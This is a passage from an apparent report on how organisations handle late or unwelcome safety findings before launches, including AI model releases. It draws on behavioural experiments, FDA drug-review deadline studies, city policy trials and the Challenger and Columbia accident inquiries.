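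People who felt more responsible were more willing to report in Park's experiment, but not in the replication by Petter and colleagues. Because the evidence is divided, a company should not assume that telling testers they are responsible will make them speak up. Culture may matter too. *Reporting bad news on software projects* describes a role-play in the United States and South Korea in which a chance to shift the blame affected American participants' willingness to report. Outside the laboratory, *Positive Psychology in Information Technology Project Management* cites a 2007 study that found bias, generally optimistic, in more than 60% of the project status reports it examined.

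### Overestimating what the reader will understand

A tester may report everything she knows and still not be understood. In 1990, Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford University, had some participants tap out well-known songs while others tried to name them. According to *Music Monday* (2019), the tappers expected listeners to recognize half of the songs, but listeners recognized only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. The listeners heard only knocks on a table, without the melody that the tappers heard in their heads.

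Tapping removes almost everything that makes a song recognizable, so its 97.5% failure rate doesn't predict how often written reports will fail. The more useful result is that the tappers greatly overestimated how much their listeners would recognize. A tester who writes "40% success with tool access" after two weeks of watching a model break into practice networks may make the same mistake, because she knows what lies behind the figure and her readers don't.

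People who know an outcome have trouble ignoring it when they judge what others would predict, even when they are paid to judge correctly. Conversable Economist's *The Curse of Knowledge* (2021) describes the 1989 experiments that gave this effect its name. One group of students saw companies' financial data for 1970 to 1979 and forecast the 1980 results. A second group also saw the actual 1980 results and earned money by guessing the first group's forecasts. Their guesses leaned toward the actual results. When the students could trade on their guesses in a market, the error fell by about half.

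Tullis and Feder (2022) ran four experiments on how repeated exposure to trivia questions biases people's estimates of what others know. Familiarity with a safety finding may similarly bias a tester's estimate of what an executive knows, so the tester who knows the finding best may be the wrong person to judge whether the executive's summary is clear. A colleague who has never seen the test could check the summary in a few minutes.

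### Facts that stay with one member of a committee

Several people usually discuss a finding before anyone acts on it. Suppose the three members of a release committee all know the same three reasons to launch. There are also six reasons to wait, but each member knows only two of them, with no overlap. Each arrives with three reasons to launch and two to wait, so all of them favor launching. If they pooled what they knew and gave every reason equal weight, they would have six reasons to wait and three to launch.

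In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was the best when all the information was considered. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided his good points among the members, fewer than a quarter of groups chose him, although each group still had all the facts between them. Stasser and Titus introduced this arrangement, which psychologists call a hidden profile.

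A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which the facts that point to the best answer are split among a group's members. The studies covered more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information. They spent far more of the discussion on facts everyone already knew than on facts only one member knew. Groups did better when they brought up more of these unshared facts. Whether they met in person or by computer made no difference.

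The average effect that Lu and colleagues found may be smaller than reported. A comparison that UNSW lists among its research news covered 15 meta-analyses and large replications of the same experiments in many laboratories. On average, the effects in the meta-analyses were almost three times as large as those in the replications. Even a third of the effect that Lu and colleagues found would be a serious problem for a release committee.

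*Beyond group level* reports two experiments in which individuals formed an initial preference and then received new facts without a group discussion. They still judged the new facts by whether they fitted that preference. By comparing these individuals with real groups, the researchers estimated that almost half of all groups would choose wrongly even if they exchanged every relevant fact. If the members of a committee have each decided to launch before they meet, a longer meeting would therefore help them share more facts, but it would not stop them from judging those facts by whether they support a launch.

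Asking someone to argue against the group's favorite option can help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to see. Better decisions may justify the conflict in a committee that meets once, but if members have to work together on every release, the conflict could make them less willing to speak the next time.

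Laboratory groups also differ from a good release committee in that the students did not know who held which facts. The chair of a release committee knows which member speaks for cybersecurity and can ask her directly, but may not know what to ask if the important point depends on combining her result with someone else's.

### Looking for agreement after deciding

An executive often has a preliminary view of the launch before the test results arrive. In experiments by Eva Jonas, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001), participants made a preliminary decision and then chose which further articles to read, knowing from short summaries which side each article took. They preferred articles that supported their decision, and the preference was stronger when they saw the summaries one at a time than when they saw them all together.

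Jonas and colleagues attributed the difference to commitment. Each new summary made participants think about their decision again, which made them more attached to it. Safety results also usually arrive one at a time, as each team finishes. A committee that saw the main results together, before anyone had stated a preference, would avoid both conditions that strengthened the bias, but it would have to wait for the slowest test.

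A 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues found a moderate preference for information that supports people's existing views, averaging about a third of a standard deviation. Participants in these experiments chose what to read. An executive can't as easily avoid a damning report, but she decides which results to question and whether to ask for another test.

### Continuing because the project is nearly finished

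People also find it hard to stop something they have almost finished. In a 1985 experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, participants imagined running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. The plane was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better one. 85% of participants said they would spend the last $1 million to finish it. When nothing had been spent so far, 17% of other participants said they would put $1 million into the same plane.

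Arkes and Blumer blamed the money already spent, which economists call a sunk cost. But the first plane was also nearly finished. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland (1993) varied the money spent and the degree of completion independently. Being closer to completion made participants much more willing to continue, while the money spent had little effect. Boehne and Paese (2000) tested this explanation further and again found that people were more willing to continue when a project was close to completion.

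Finishing a project after bad news can be sensible. Suppose a product costs 10 to develop, spread evenly over the work, and the company learns partway through that it will earn only 3. If the work is 90% done, the company has 1 left to spend and gains 2 by finishing. If it is half done, the company has 5 left to spend and would lose 2, so it should stop. Both choices depend only on the remaining costs and benefits, not on what has already been spent. People show bias when they continue because they are 90% done, even though the last tenth will cost 5 and the product will still earn only 3. To detect this bias, an experiment has to vary how much of the work is done while keeping the remaining costs and benefits the same.

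A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues examined causes of escalation of commitment, which means continuing with a failing course of action. These causes included closeness to completion, sunk costs and personal responsibility. When the nearly finished project in an experiment was also cheaper to finish, people may have had a sensible reason to continue. Averaging results across such experiments cannot separate that reason from bias.

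An AI model is almost finished when its last safety results arrive, so completing the release costs little. That is a sound reason to continue only if the cost is still low after counting the harm a flaw could do. In the example above, if the finding means an expected harm of 4, finishing the last tenth earns 3 but costs 1 in remaining work and 4 in expected harm, for a net loss of 2. An executive who counts only the remaining week of engineering leaves out the expected harm, which is most of the cost.

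### Ignoring a warning because of who brings it

Auditors of software projects complain that managers hear their warnings and continue anyway. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey named this the deaf effect after interviewing auditors, some of whom had lost their jobs for speaking up. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) describes a role-play test of the effect that varied the credibility of the auditor reporting the bad news. Participants found the warning more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to abandon the failing plan.

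The experiment in Cuellar's *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (2007) is the closest of these to a release decision. It asked 105 undergraduates to act as a project leader who has just heard of serious problems and must either put the system into use or hold it for more testing. They took the warning more seriously if the person reporting it was credible and had the job of reporting such things. Their decisions also depended on their appetite for risk. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) likewise found that people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job did not include reporting it, which suggests that an engineer who happens to find a flaw outside the official tests may be ignored.

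Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, proposed that managers listen more to a messenger they see as a helpful partner, and their results with students and practitioners supported this. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* repeated the comparison with accounting students in Belgium and also varied the board's support for its auditors. Some students read that the executive board strongly backed the auditors and followed up on their advice, and others read that the board ignored them.

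For the 78 students who gave usable answers, the relationship with the auditor strongly affected whether they continued the troubled project, but the board's backing for the auditor had no overall effect. That backing seemed to help an auditor whom students saw as an opponent, but it may have made them less willing to listen to one they saw as a partner. Each of the four conditions had only about 20 students, so this last result needs repeating before any company relies on it.

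The treatment was also heavy-handed. The scenario called the unpopular auditor an "OPPONENT WHO IS NOT TO BE TRUSTED", which would be expected to make students trust him less. Distrust is not always a bias, since an executive who has received many false alarms from the same team may be right to discount the next one. To show bias, an experiment would have to tell participants how often the messenger had been right before and check whether they discounted the warning by more than that record justified.

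### From students to executives

The Belgian students were on average under 23 and had about three months of work experience, while Park's students had two and a half years. None of them had promised a product to customers, hired the people who built it or argued for it in front of a board, and they knew that nobody would suffer if they chose badly. Nuijten and colleagues' practitioners gave similar answers to the students, so the students' age and inexperience may matter less. But the practitioners were also reading a page about an imaginary project and had no more at stake than the students.

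Real launches differ from these experiments, and it is hard to say which way this distorts the results. An executive has stronger reasons to ignore a warning, including revenue, reputation and pride. She also has stronger reasons to heed it, since she may have to answer for the harm, and her staff can check the finding. Park's students could only report the problem or not, and Cuellar's could only launch or hold, but an executive can also delay by a week or release the model to a few hundred customers.

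Written scenarios also give participants information that executives often lack. Cuellar's participants learned that the problems were serious, whereas an executive usually has to work out whether they are. Park asked students what they would do rather than observing what they did. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a habit exists than of how often it determines a launch decision. Rosen and Tesser's 26% is not an estimate of the share of safety findings that testers pass on.

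The deaf-effect experiments described here vary who brings the warning but not when it arrives. A direct test of late findings could use the numbers from the earlier launch example, where launching a flawed model loses 100 and breaking contracts costs 15. Two groups of experienced managers would receive the same conclusive report of a flaw, one before signing the contracts and the other after. Canceling is the better choice for both groups, so if a larger share of the second group launched, the difference would be due to bias and not a sensible response to the cost of withdrawing.

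### Treating a lucky escape as a success

An executive who overrules a warning and sees nothing go wrong may treat the next warning differently. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants, who included students as well as NASA staff and contractors, judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped disaster only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

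In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover on through bad weather or stop. Those who learned that earlier missions had come through similar weather unharmed chose to drive on more often, because the near misses made the danger feel smaller. The same pattern appears in the history of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, so a modest change of mind is reasonable. An executive might think a known flaw has either a 10% or a 50% chance of causing serious harm in each release, and consider the two equally likely. Her overall estimate would then be 30%. It should fall to about 24% after one release without harm, and to about 10% after ten in a row, if someone would have noticed the harm. If she treats the first harmless release as proof that the testers were wrong, she makes the same mistake that Dillon and Tinsley's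 participants made about the lucky manager.

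## Studies of deadlines and of whether evidence gets used

Drug regulators review drugs under deadlines they know in advance, and public records show which approved drugs later cause harm. Researchers can use these records to test whether a fixed deadline makes safety decisions worse, though in medicine rather than AI. Unlike the students in the experiments, regulators make real decisions that affect patients and their own reputations.

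### How the drug review clock works

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. Reviews took 33 months on average in 1991, and patients' groups and drug companies wanted faster decisions. In the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted a "review clock" that starts when a company submits its application.

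*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) sets out the FDA's targets. By 1997 the agency had to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and on 90% of priority applications, which are for drugs that promise a major advance, within 6 months. A second law in 1997 required it to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months by 2002. If the agency missed its targets, Congress could let the fees lapse. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

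A decision one day late counts as a miss, the same as one a year late. Under a 12-month deadline, reviewers therefore have a strong reason to finish reviewing a drug in month 11 and much less reason to hurry in month 13. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who led much of this research, thinks missing a single deadline mainly hurts the agency's reputation, because investors, analysts and patients' groups start to complain. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* also describes a mathematical model he built with Justin Grimmer, in which doubling the penalty for lateness can increase errors fourfold or more.

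### Approvals just before the deadline

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) examined how long the FDA took to review 1,034 drugs that it approved between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance, in each month of review, that a drug still awaiting approval would receive it. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

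The peak for standard drugs also moved when the law changed, from month 12 under the first deadline to month 10 under the second. Drugs presumably didn't become quicker to evaluate in 1997, so the deadline was almost certainly affecting the timing of decisions.

Moving a decision does no harm if the reviewers were ready to make it. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn therefore counted the safety withdrawals and new black-box warnings, the most serious kind of warning on a US drug label, that followed approval. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA approved 97 of the 313 drugs in the study within two months of the deadline. Of those 97, 14 (14%) later had one of these severe problems, compared with 7 (3%) of the other 216.

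Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA immediately disputed the data and could not reproduce the figures. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's data less than a third did, so the two sides disagreed about which drugs belonged in which group. Janet Woodcock, the head of drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready, and could refuse approval altogether if there was any question about safety.

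In July 2008 Carpenter published corrected figures covering one more year. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that severe problems had affected 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. He admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records, and released his data with a 151-page memo. The new percentages work out to about 13 problem drugs near the deadline and 11 among the rest. The near-deadline rate was now three times the other rate, down from more than four times, mainly because the comparison group had about 11 problem drugs instead of 7. With only about two dozen problem drugs in a study, a few missing warnings can noticeably change the result.

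The 2012 study followed 337 drugs and adjusted for more of the differences among them. Near-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. Near-deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts. But few drugs are withdrawn, and the standard error Carpenter and colleagues report for the withdrawal figure gives a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32. Near-deadline drugs probably did have more safety problems, but the size of the difference is too uncertain to rely on.

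A rushed review can do harm even when the drug deserves approval, because the FDA also decides which doses to allow and what the label must warn about. It usually settles the label near the end of the review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that deadlines made them rush the labels and consult less with outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. The evidence was weaker for near-deadline drugs, with a statistically significant result in only one of two models.

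If this explanation is right, some of the later warnings concerned risks that the agency could have described in the original label. Suppose reviewers see signs in a trial that a drug harms people with weak kidneys, but they have two days left to finish the label and leave the finding in an appendix. Doctors then prescribe the drug to those patients without knowing about the possible harm, even though the agency had the finding before it finished the label.

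### Why hard cases may explain the pattern

Near-deadline drugs could have a worse safety record even if no reviewer rushed. Suppose the FDA reviews 200 easy drugs, of which 3% later cause severe problems, and 100 hard ones, of which 15% do. Reviewers give every drug the time it needs. Because hard drugs need longer, 80 of them finish in the last two months before the deadline, compared with 20 of the easy ones. Then 12.6% of the near-deadline drugs would cause severe problems, compared with 4.2% of the others. That is close to what Carpenter found, even though the deadline in this example didn't cause any of the difference.

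The researchers tried to rule this out. The 2012 study adjusted for the disease each drug treats, its priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year. It also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times. It then compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at a comparable point in the review before 1992, when that point had no special meaning. The results remained after these checks. In the 2008 study, near-deadline drugs were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind or to treat diseases that often put people in the hospital.

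Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues found that drugs approved near the deadline had a substantially different history after approval from drugs approved very early or after the deadline. This counts against the simplest version of the hard-case explanation. If difficulty alone explained the differences, the hardest drugs should run past the deadline and have the worst record. However, some of the drugs approved late may be ones that the FDA sent back, giving the company time to correct the fault that made them dangerous.

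None of these comparisons accounts for the reviewer's private doubts. An ordinary drug for a common disease might have one strange liver result that keeps its reviewer busy until month 10 and also predicts safety problems later. According to the 2012 study itself, no method can remove such hidden differences from records of this kind. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and CTV News listed it among the near-deadline approvals that went wrong. But Carpenter told reporters that nobody could pick out a single drug and say that two more months would have made the difference.

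### Deadlines that nobody imposed

The end of a calendar year makes a better test, because drugs are no harder to judge in December than in other months. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, applied this test to 3,312 US approvals and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. They knew of no regulator with a formal target for the calendar year, and the FDA's reporting year ends in September.

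December nevertheless accounted for 15% of US approvals and 21% of the others, when an even spread would give about 8%. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and before holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not abroad, and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States or Europe. Differences between the drugs can't easily explain this pattern. Cohen, Gurun and Li think that regulators like to finish pending work before a natural break.

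In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The result held in the American data when the researchers adjusted for how widely people used each drug. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, reports per December drug were about 10% higher.

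Cohen, Gurun and Li found that drugs approved in December did not have more novel chemistry, were not more often the first to act on a particular target in the body, and had not spent unusually long under review. A drug can be difficult without being novel, but these findings make it less plausible that regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Hard cases are a more plausible explanation for the pattern around review deadlines.

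Drug companies might also time risky applications to come due in December, hoping for a lenient reviewer. They would do this by submitting standard applications in February and priority ones in June. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others, which is evidence against such tactics. The result also counts slightly against the rushing explanation. Drugs due in December are presumably more likely than others to be approved then, so some of the harm from rushing should show up in that group, though the effect may have been too diluted to detect.

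Cohen, Gurun and Li also estimated the number of extra adverse reports and deaths. On average, 77 drugs a year won approval in December in the United States and Europe, and drugs approved in other months had about 1,200 adverse reports each. A 20% increase gives roughly 18,500 extra reports a year. Since 7.6% of US reports involve a death, that would mean about 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raised the figure to as many as 9,000. In these estimates, every reported death counts as one the drug caused, but a report records only a suspicion. The calculation also leaves out patients whom a faster approval helped. If regulators are generally too cautious, a quicker review could save more people than it harms.

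The 2008 study's findings are also still contested. Cohen, Gurun and Li cite two publications that challenge the robustness of those findings, the more recent being a 2017 paper co-written by Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist. Cohen, Gurun and Li's own results don't depend on the disputed dates, because they use the calendar instead of the review clock.

The informal deadlines are probably the closer comparison for an AI company. A company faces no fine for missing its own launch date, but its staff may still want to finish a review before a holiday or the end of a quarter. Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest two remedies for regulators. Regulators could cap a month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months. They could also use a "holding tank", in which drugs approved in the busy period get one more check in January before they go on sale. A holding tank would suit a company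 that wants to keep its decision date but can wait a few weeks to act on the decision.

### Good results that cities did not use

More time for testing would not help if nobody used the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials in 30 US cities. Between 2015 and 2019, city departments had tested better ways of writing to residents with the help of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. In one trial, the city sent people with overdue traffic fines either the usual letter or a simpler one, and counted how many in each group paid within three months.

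These trials had few of the usual obstacles. City staff helped design them, lawyers could object before the trials began, and the changes cost little. The consultants presented the results in a short, nontechnical report. When several city employees were asked about the results years later, 14 of their 15 answers were right.

Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department whether it had used the new wording after the trial. Departments had used it in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%.

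| Type of trial | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| New wording did worse than the old version or no message | 25% |
| New wording did better, but not significantly | 25% |
| New wording did significantly better | 30% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| The city had not sent this kind of message before | 12% |
| The city already sent this kind of message | 67% |

The strength of the evidence made less difference than forecasters expected. The researchers had asked 118 people, mostly academics and members of teams like the one that ran the trials, to predict the results. On average, they expected cities to adopt 13% of the trials with the smallest effects and 49% of those with the largest. The actual gap was smaller and not statistically significant. The forecasters also expected an existing letter to raise adoption by 11 percentage points, but it raised adoption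 by 55.

DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organizational inertia. A city that already sends a letter every month only has to change the text to adopt the result, but if the trial created the letter, somebody has to decide to keep sending it, find the staff and set up a routine. In the trials with new messages, every city that did not adopt the tested version was sending no message at all.

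The gap was just as large between trials in the same city, so better organization in cities with existing letters doesn't explain it. The cost of paper and postage doesn't explain it either, because the results were similar for online messages. But cities did not choose at random which trials used an existing letter, and officials may have had more faith in those trials from the start. When the researchers asked city employees what would have helped them adopt successful wording, a key answer was for leaders to make it a priority, while stronger evidence and reminders came last.

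If the cities had adopted every effective change, the outcomes they wanted, such as on-time payments, would have risen by 2.7 percentage points on average, but the actual gain was about 0.9 points.

An AI company's use of a safety finding may depend in the same way on whether a routine already exists for it. If every release needs a signed report on cyber risks, a new cyber result only changes the content of that report. If a result comes from a new kind of test that no report or meeting covers, someone may have to create a way for it to be considered. Inertia would also do more damage at a company, because the launch goes ahead if the company does nothing about a warning, whereas residents keep the service they had before if a city does nothing about a trial.

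The comparison has limits. A new letter threatens nobody's revenue, so these trials reveal little about findings that executives overrule. There was also no deadline for using the results. The city could have changed its letter at any time in the following years, but in most cases it didn't.

### How often officials blame bad timing

Policymakers and researchers often say that evidence arrives at the wrong time. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies, mostly about health policy. "Timing/opportunity" appeared as a barrier in 42 of them, less often than access to research (63) or the clarity, relevance and reliability of research (54). It appeared as a help in 24.

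The 29% is the share of studies that reported timing as a problem, not the share of decisions spoiled by late evidence. Each of the 42 studies counts once, whether one official mentioned timing in passing or fifty named it as their main complaint. In many of the other studies, researchers may never have asked about timing. The category also covers both research that came too late and officials who had no time to read it. Earlier results would solve the first problem but could make the second worse.

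Of the 145 underlying studies, 109 reported people's perceptions, while only 14 used documentary proof of how officials used evidence and 11 used direct observation. Academics wrote nearly all of the studies, and many of the people interviewed were also researchers. Researchers whose reports had no effect may prefer to blame the timing rather than the report. Officials may also find it more polite to say that a study came too late than that it was unconvincing. Oliver and colleagues complain of a "remarkable dearth" of reliable evidence about how policymakers use research.

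### A belief about delay that failed a test

Software engineers believe that a fault becomes much harder to fix the longer it stays in a project. One wrong sentence in the plan can lead to hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of instructions that someone then has to change. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) asked 30 researchers who select papers for leading software conferences whether they agreed with this belief, and their median agreement was 4 out of 5.

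The evidence for this belief was old and thin. Menzies and colleagues found only nine sources based on real projects, and most later writers repeated a 1981 book that used data from large 1970s systems. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM had reported that on large projects a fault cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but nobody could check the underlying data. One NASA center had found that some less critical faults took only slightly longer to fix late in a project (1.5 hours) than early (1.2 hours).

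Menzies and colleagues analyzed 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that fixing a fault in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than fixing it soon after it was introduced. They suggest that modern tools have made changes easier than in the days of punch cards, and that the old rule that later fixes take much more effort may now hold only for certain kinds of projects.

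Their test was demanding. A fix counted as "very much" harder in one phase only if it took more effort than the fixes in all earlier phases combined. If a fault took 1 hour to fix during design and 1.5 hours during coding, it would have to take more than 2.5 hours during testing. A smaller increase could still matter to a team launching in three days. All 171 projects also used the same development method, which came from the employer of two of the four authors. They disclosed this and argued that the method mainly improves how work is recorded. But a team that records its faults so carefully may also be unusually good at fixing them.

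Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of making a repair, not costs such as the refunds and broken contracts in the earlier launch example, so late safety findings could still be costly. Engineers might need two days to retrain a model to refuse a dangerous request whether they start before or after the launch, but after the launch, people can exploit the flaw during those two days.

The study also gives reason for caution about the evidence in Oliver's review. Experts agreed that delay raises costs in software projects because the claim was plausible and familiar, but researchers did not find the effect when they checked a large set of projects. The belief that late evidence goes unused may be better founded, but few studies have checked it against records of actual decisions.

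### The missing dates of individual warnings

The drug studies measure the quality of decisions and the city study measures whether evidence got used, but none of them records when a particular warning reached the person who could act on it. A newer drug study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026), has the same gap. It covers 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, of which 36 later prompted an FDA safety action such as a new warning. The first action came a median of 2.2 years after approval, but a doctor or reviewer may have noticed the problem long before the agency acted.

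For example, two drugs might each get a black-box warning two years after approval. With the first, a reviewer found the danger in month 9, but her note reached the label team a day after the team had finished its work. With the second, the side effect was so rare that nobody could have seen it until 100,000 people had taken the drug. Only the first case involved a finding that reached the label team too late, but the records would look the same for both.

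To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know when someone first had the result, when it reached a person with the power to act, and when acting on it became difficult. The researcher would also need data on the warnings that worked. The FDA approves about 60% of new drug applications, and both sets of drug studies leave out the rest. If a reviewer's warning in month 9 persuaded the agency to refuse a dangerous drug, that drug is not in the data, so the studies cannot show what share of warnings arrive in time.

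## What the Challenger, Columbia and General Motors inquiries found

Accident investigators can often establish the dates that the drug and city studies lack, because they can read memos and logs and question the people who wrote them. Those who investigated the Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003) space shuttle accidents and a faulty General Motors ignition switch (2014) had enough of this material to trace individual findings through an organization.

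### Challenger: a year of warnings about the seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber rings, called O-rings, to keep the burning gas inside. Launch approval passed up four levels, starting with Thiokol. The second level was project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, including Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, and his boss, Stanley Reinartz. The third was Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program from Houston, and the fourth was Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters.

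According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, cold became a concern after a launch in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F, the lowest temperature up to then. Hot gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between segments and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol told Marshall in February that low temperatures made this more likely but that the risk was acceptable. An 18-page briefing for a review at Marshall included this assessment. When the subject reached headquarters on February 21, Marshall had cut the briefing to one chart, which did not mention temperature.

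Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal around it moves. In a launch, the seal has less than a second to work. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

On June 25, engineers inspecting a joint from an April flight found that the first ring had never sealed and that gas had eaten into the second. Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", a formal flag on a problem that managers must deal with before flying. He then waived it for every later flight, six times in a row before Challenger. NASA's rules required such constraints to be reported to Aldrich's level, but the Rogers Commission found that neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about this one.

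On July 31, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure in another type of joint could cost lives. Thiokol and Marshall managers told headquarters on August 19 that the seal problem was critical but that it was safe to keep flying. Lund set up a task force the next day. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began his October 1 report on its progress with the word "HELP!" Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, and he told his colleagues on the task force so. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

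In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol asked to close this one, although the redesign was unfinished, and Marshall staff recorded it as closed. Mulloy called that a clerical error and said it was why the constraint never came up at Challenger's readiness review. But the entry closing the problem is dated January 23, eight days after the main review, so the error may explain less than he suggested.

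### The night before the launch

NASA called off a launch on January 27, 1986, because of crosswinds. When managers asked whether anyone saw a problem with trying again the next morning, nobody mentioned the boosters. Thiokol's engineers met at about 2:30 p.m., after learning that the temperature would fall to around 20°F overnight, and by 5:45 they were on the phone with Marshall. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, understood them to be recommending a delay and advised telling Aldrich. Reinartz thought they were only raising questions. He later confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he was the one who decided not to take the matter to Aldrich.

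In a second call, which began at 8:45 p.m., Lund recommended against launching if the O-rings were below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately but took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

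Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about half an hour later to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the commission that the O-ring question was for managers at his level to resolve, and that they had done so. At 5 a.m. the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the concern and how they had settled it, but Lucas was outside the chain that approved launches. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. with its joints at about 31°F. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director said they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

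The engineers' finding came in time to stop the launch. NASA had postponed the launch for wind the day before and could have postponed it again. Thiokol's managers and Mulloy heard the engineers' case and overruled it. The finding did not reach Aldrich and Moore, who had the authority to stop the launch.

The engineers also faced an unusual burden of proof. Lund said Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove the motor would fail and could not. Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold increased the danger. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that proof had been impossible. Only one of the six joints failed even on that flight, so a prediction that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

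### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for images.

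| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17 | Bob Page, head of the group that reviews launch film | Wayne Hale, a launch manager | On January 22, Hale called a Defense Department contact who did not normally handle such requests |
| January 21 | Bob White, a manager at a contractor | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager | Austin asked the Defense Department what a request would involve |
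| January 21 | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the engineers analyzing the impact | Paul Shack, a manager in his own department | Shack told him the next day that shuttle managers were not seeking images |

None of these requests began in the official channel, which led through the mission managers to a flight controller. Rocha's team sent its request through his department mainly because mission managers had taken little part in the team's work. As a result, shuttle managers saw the request as something the engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

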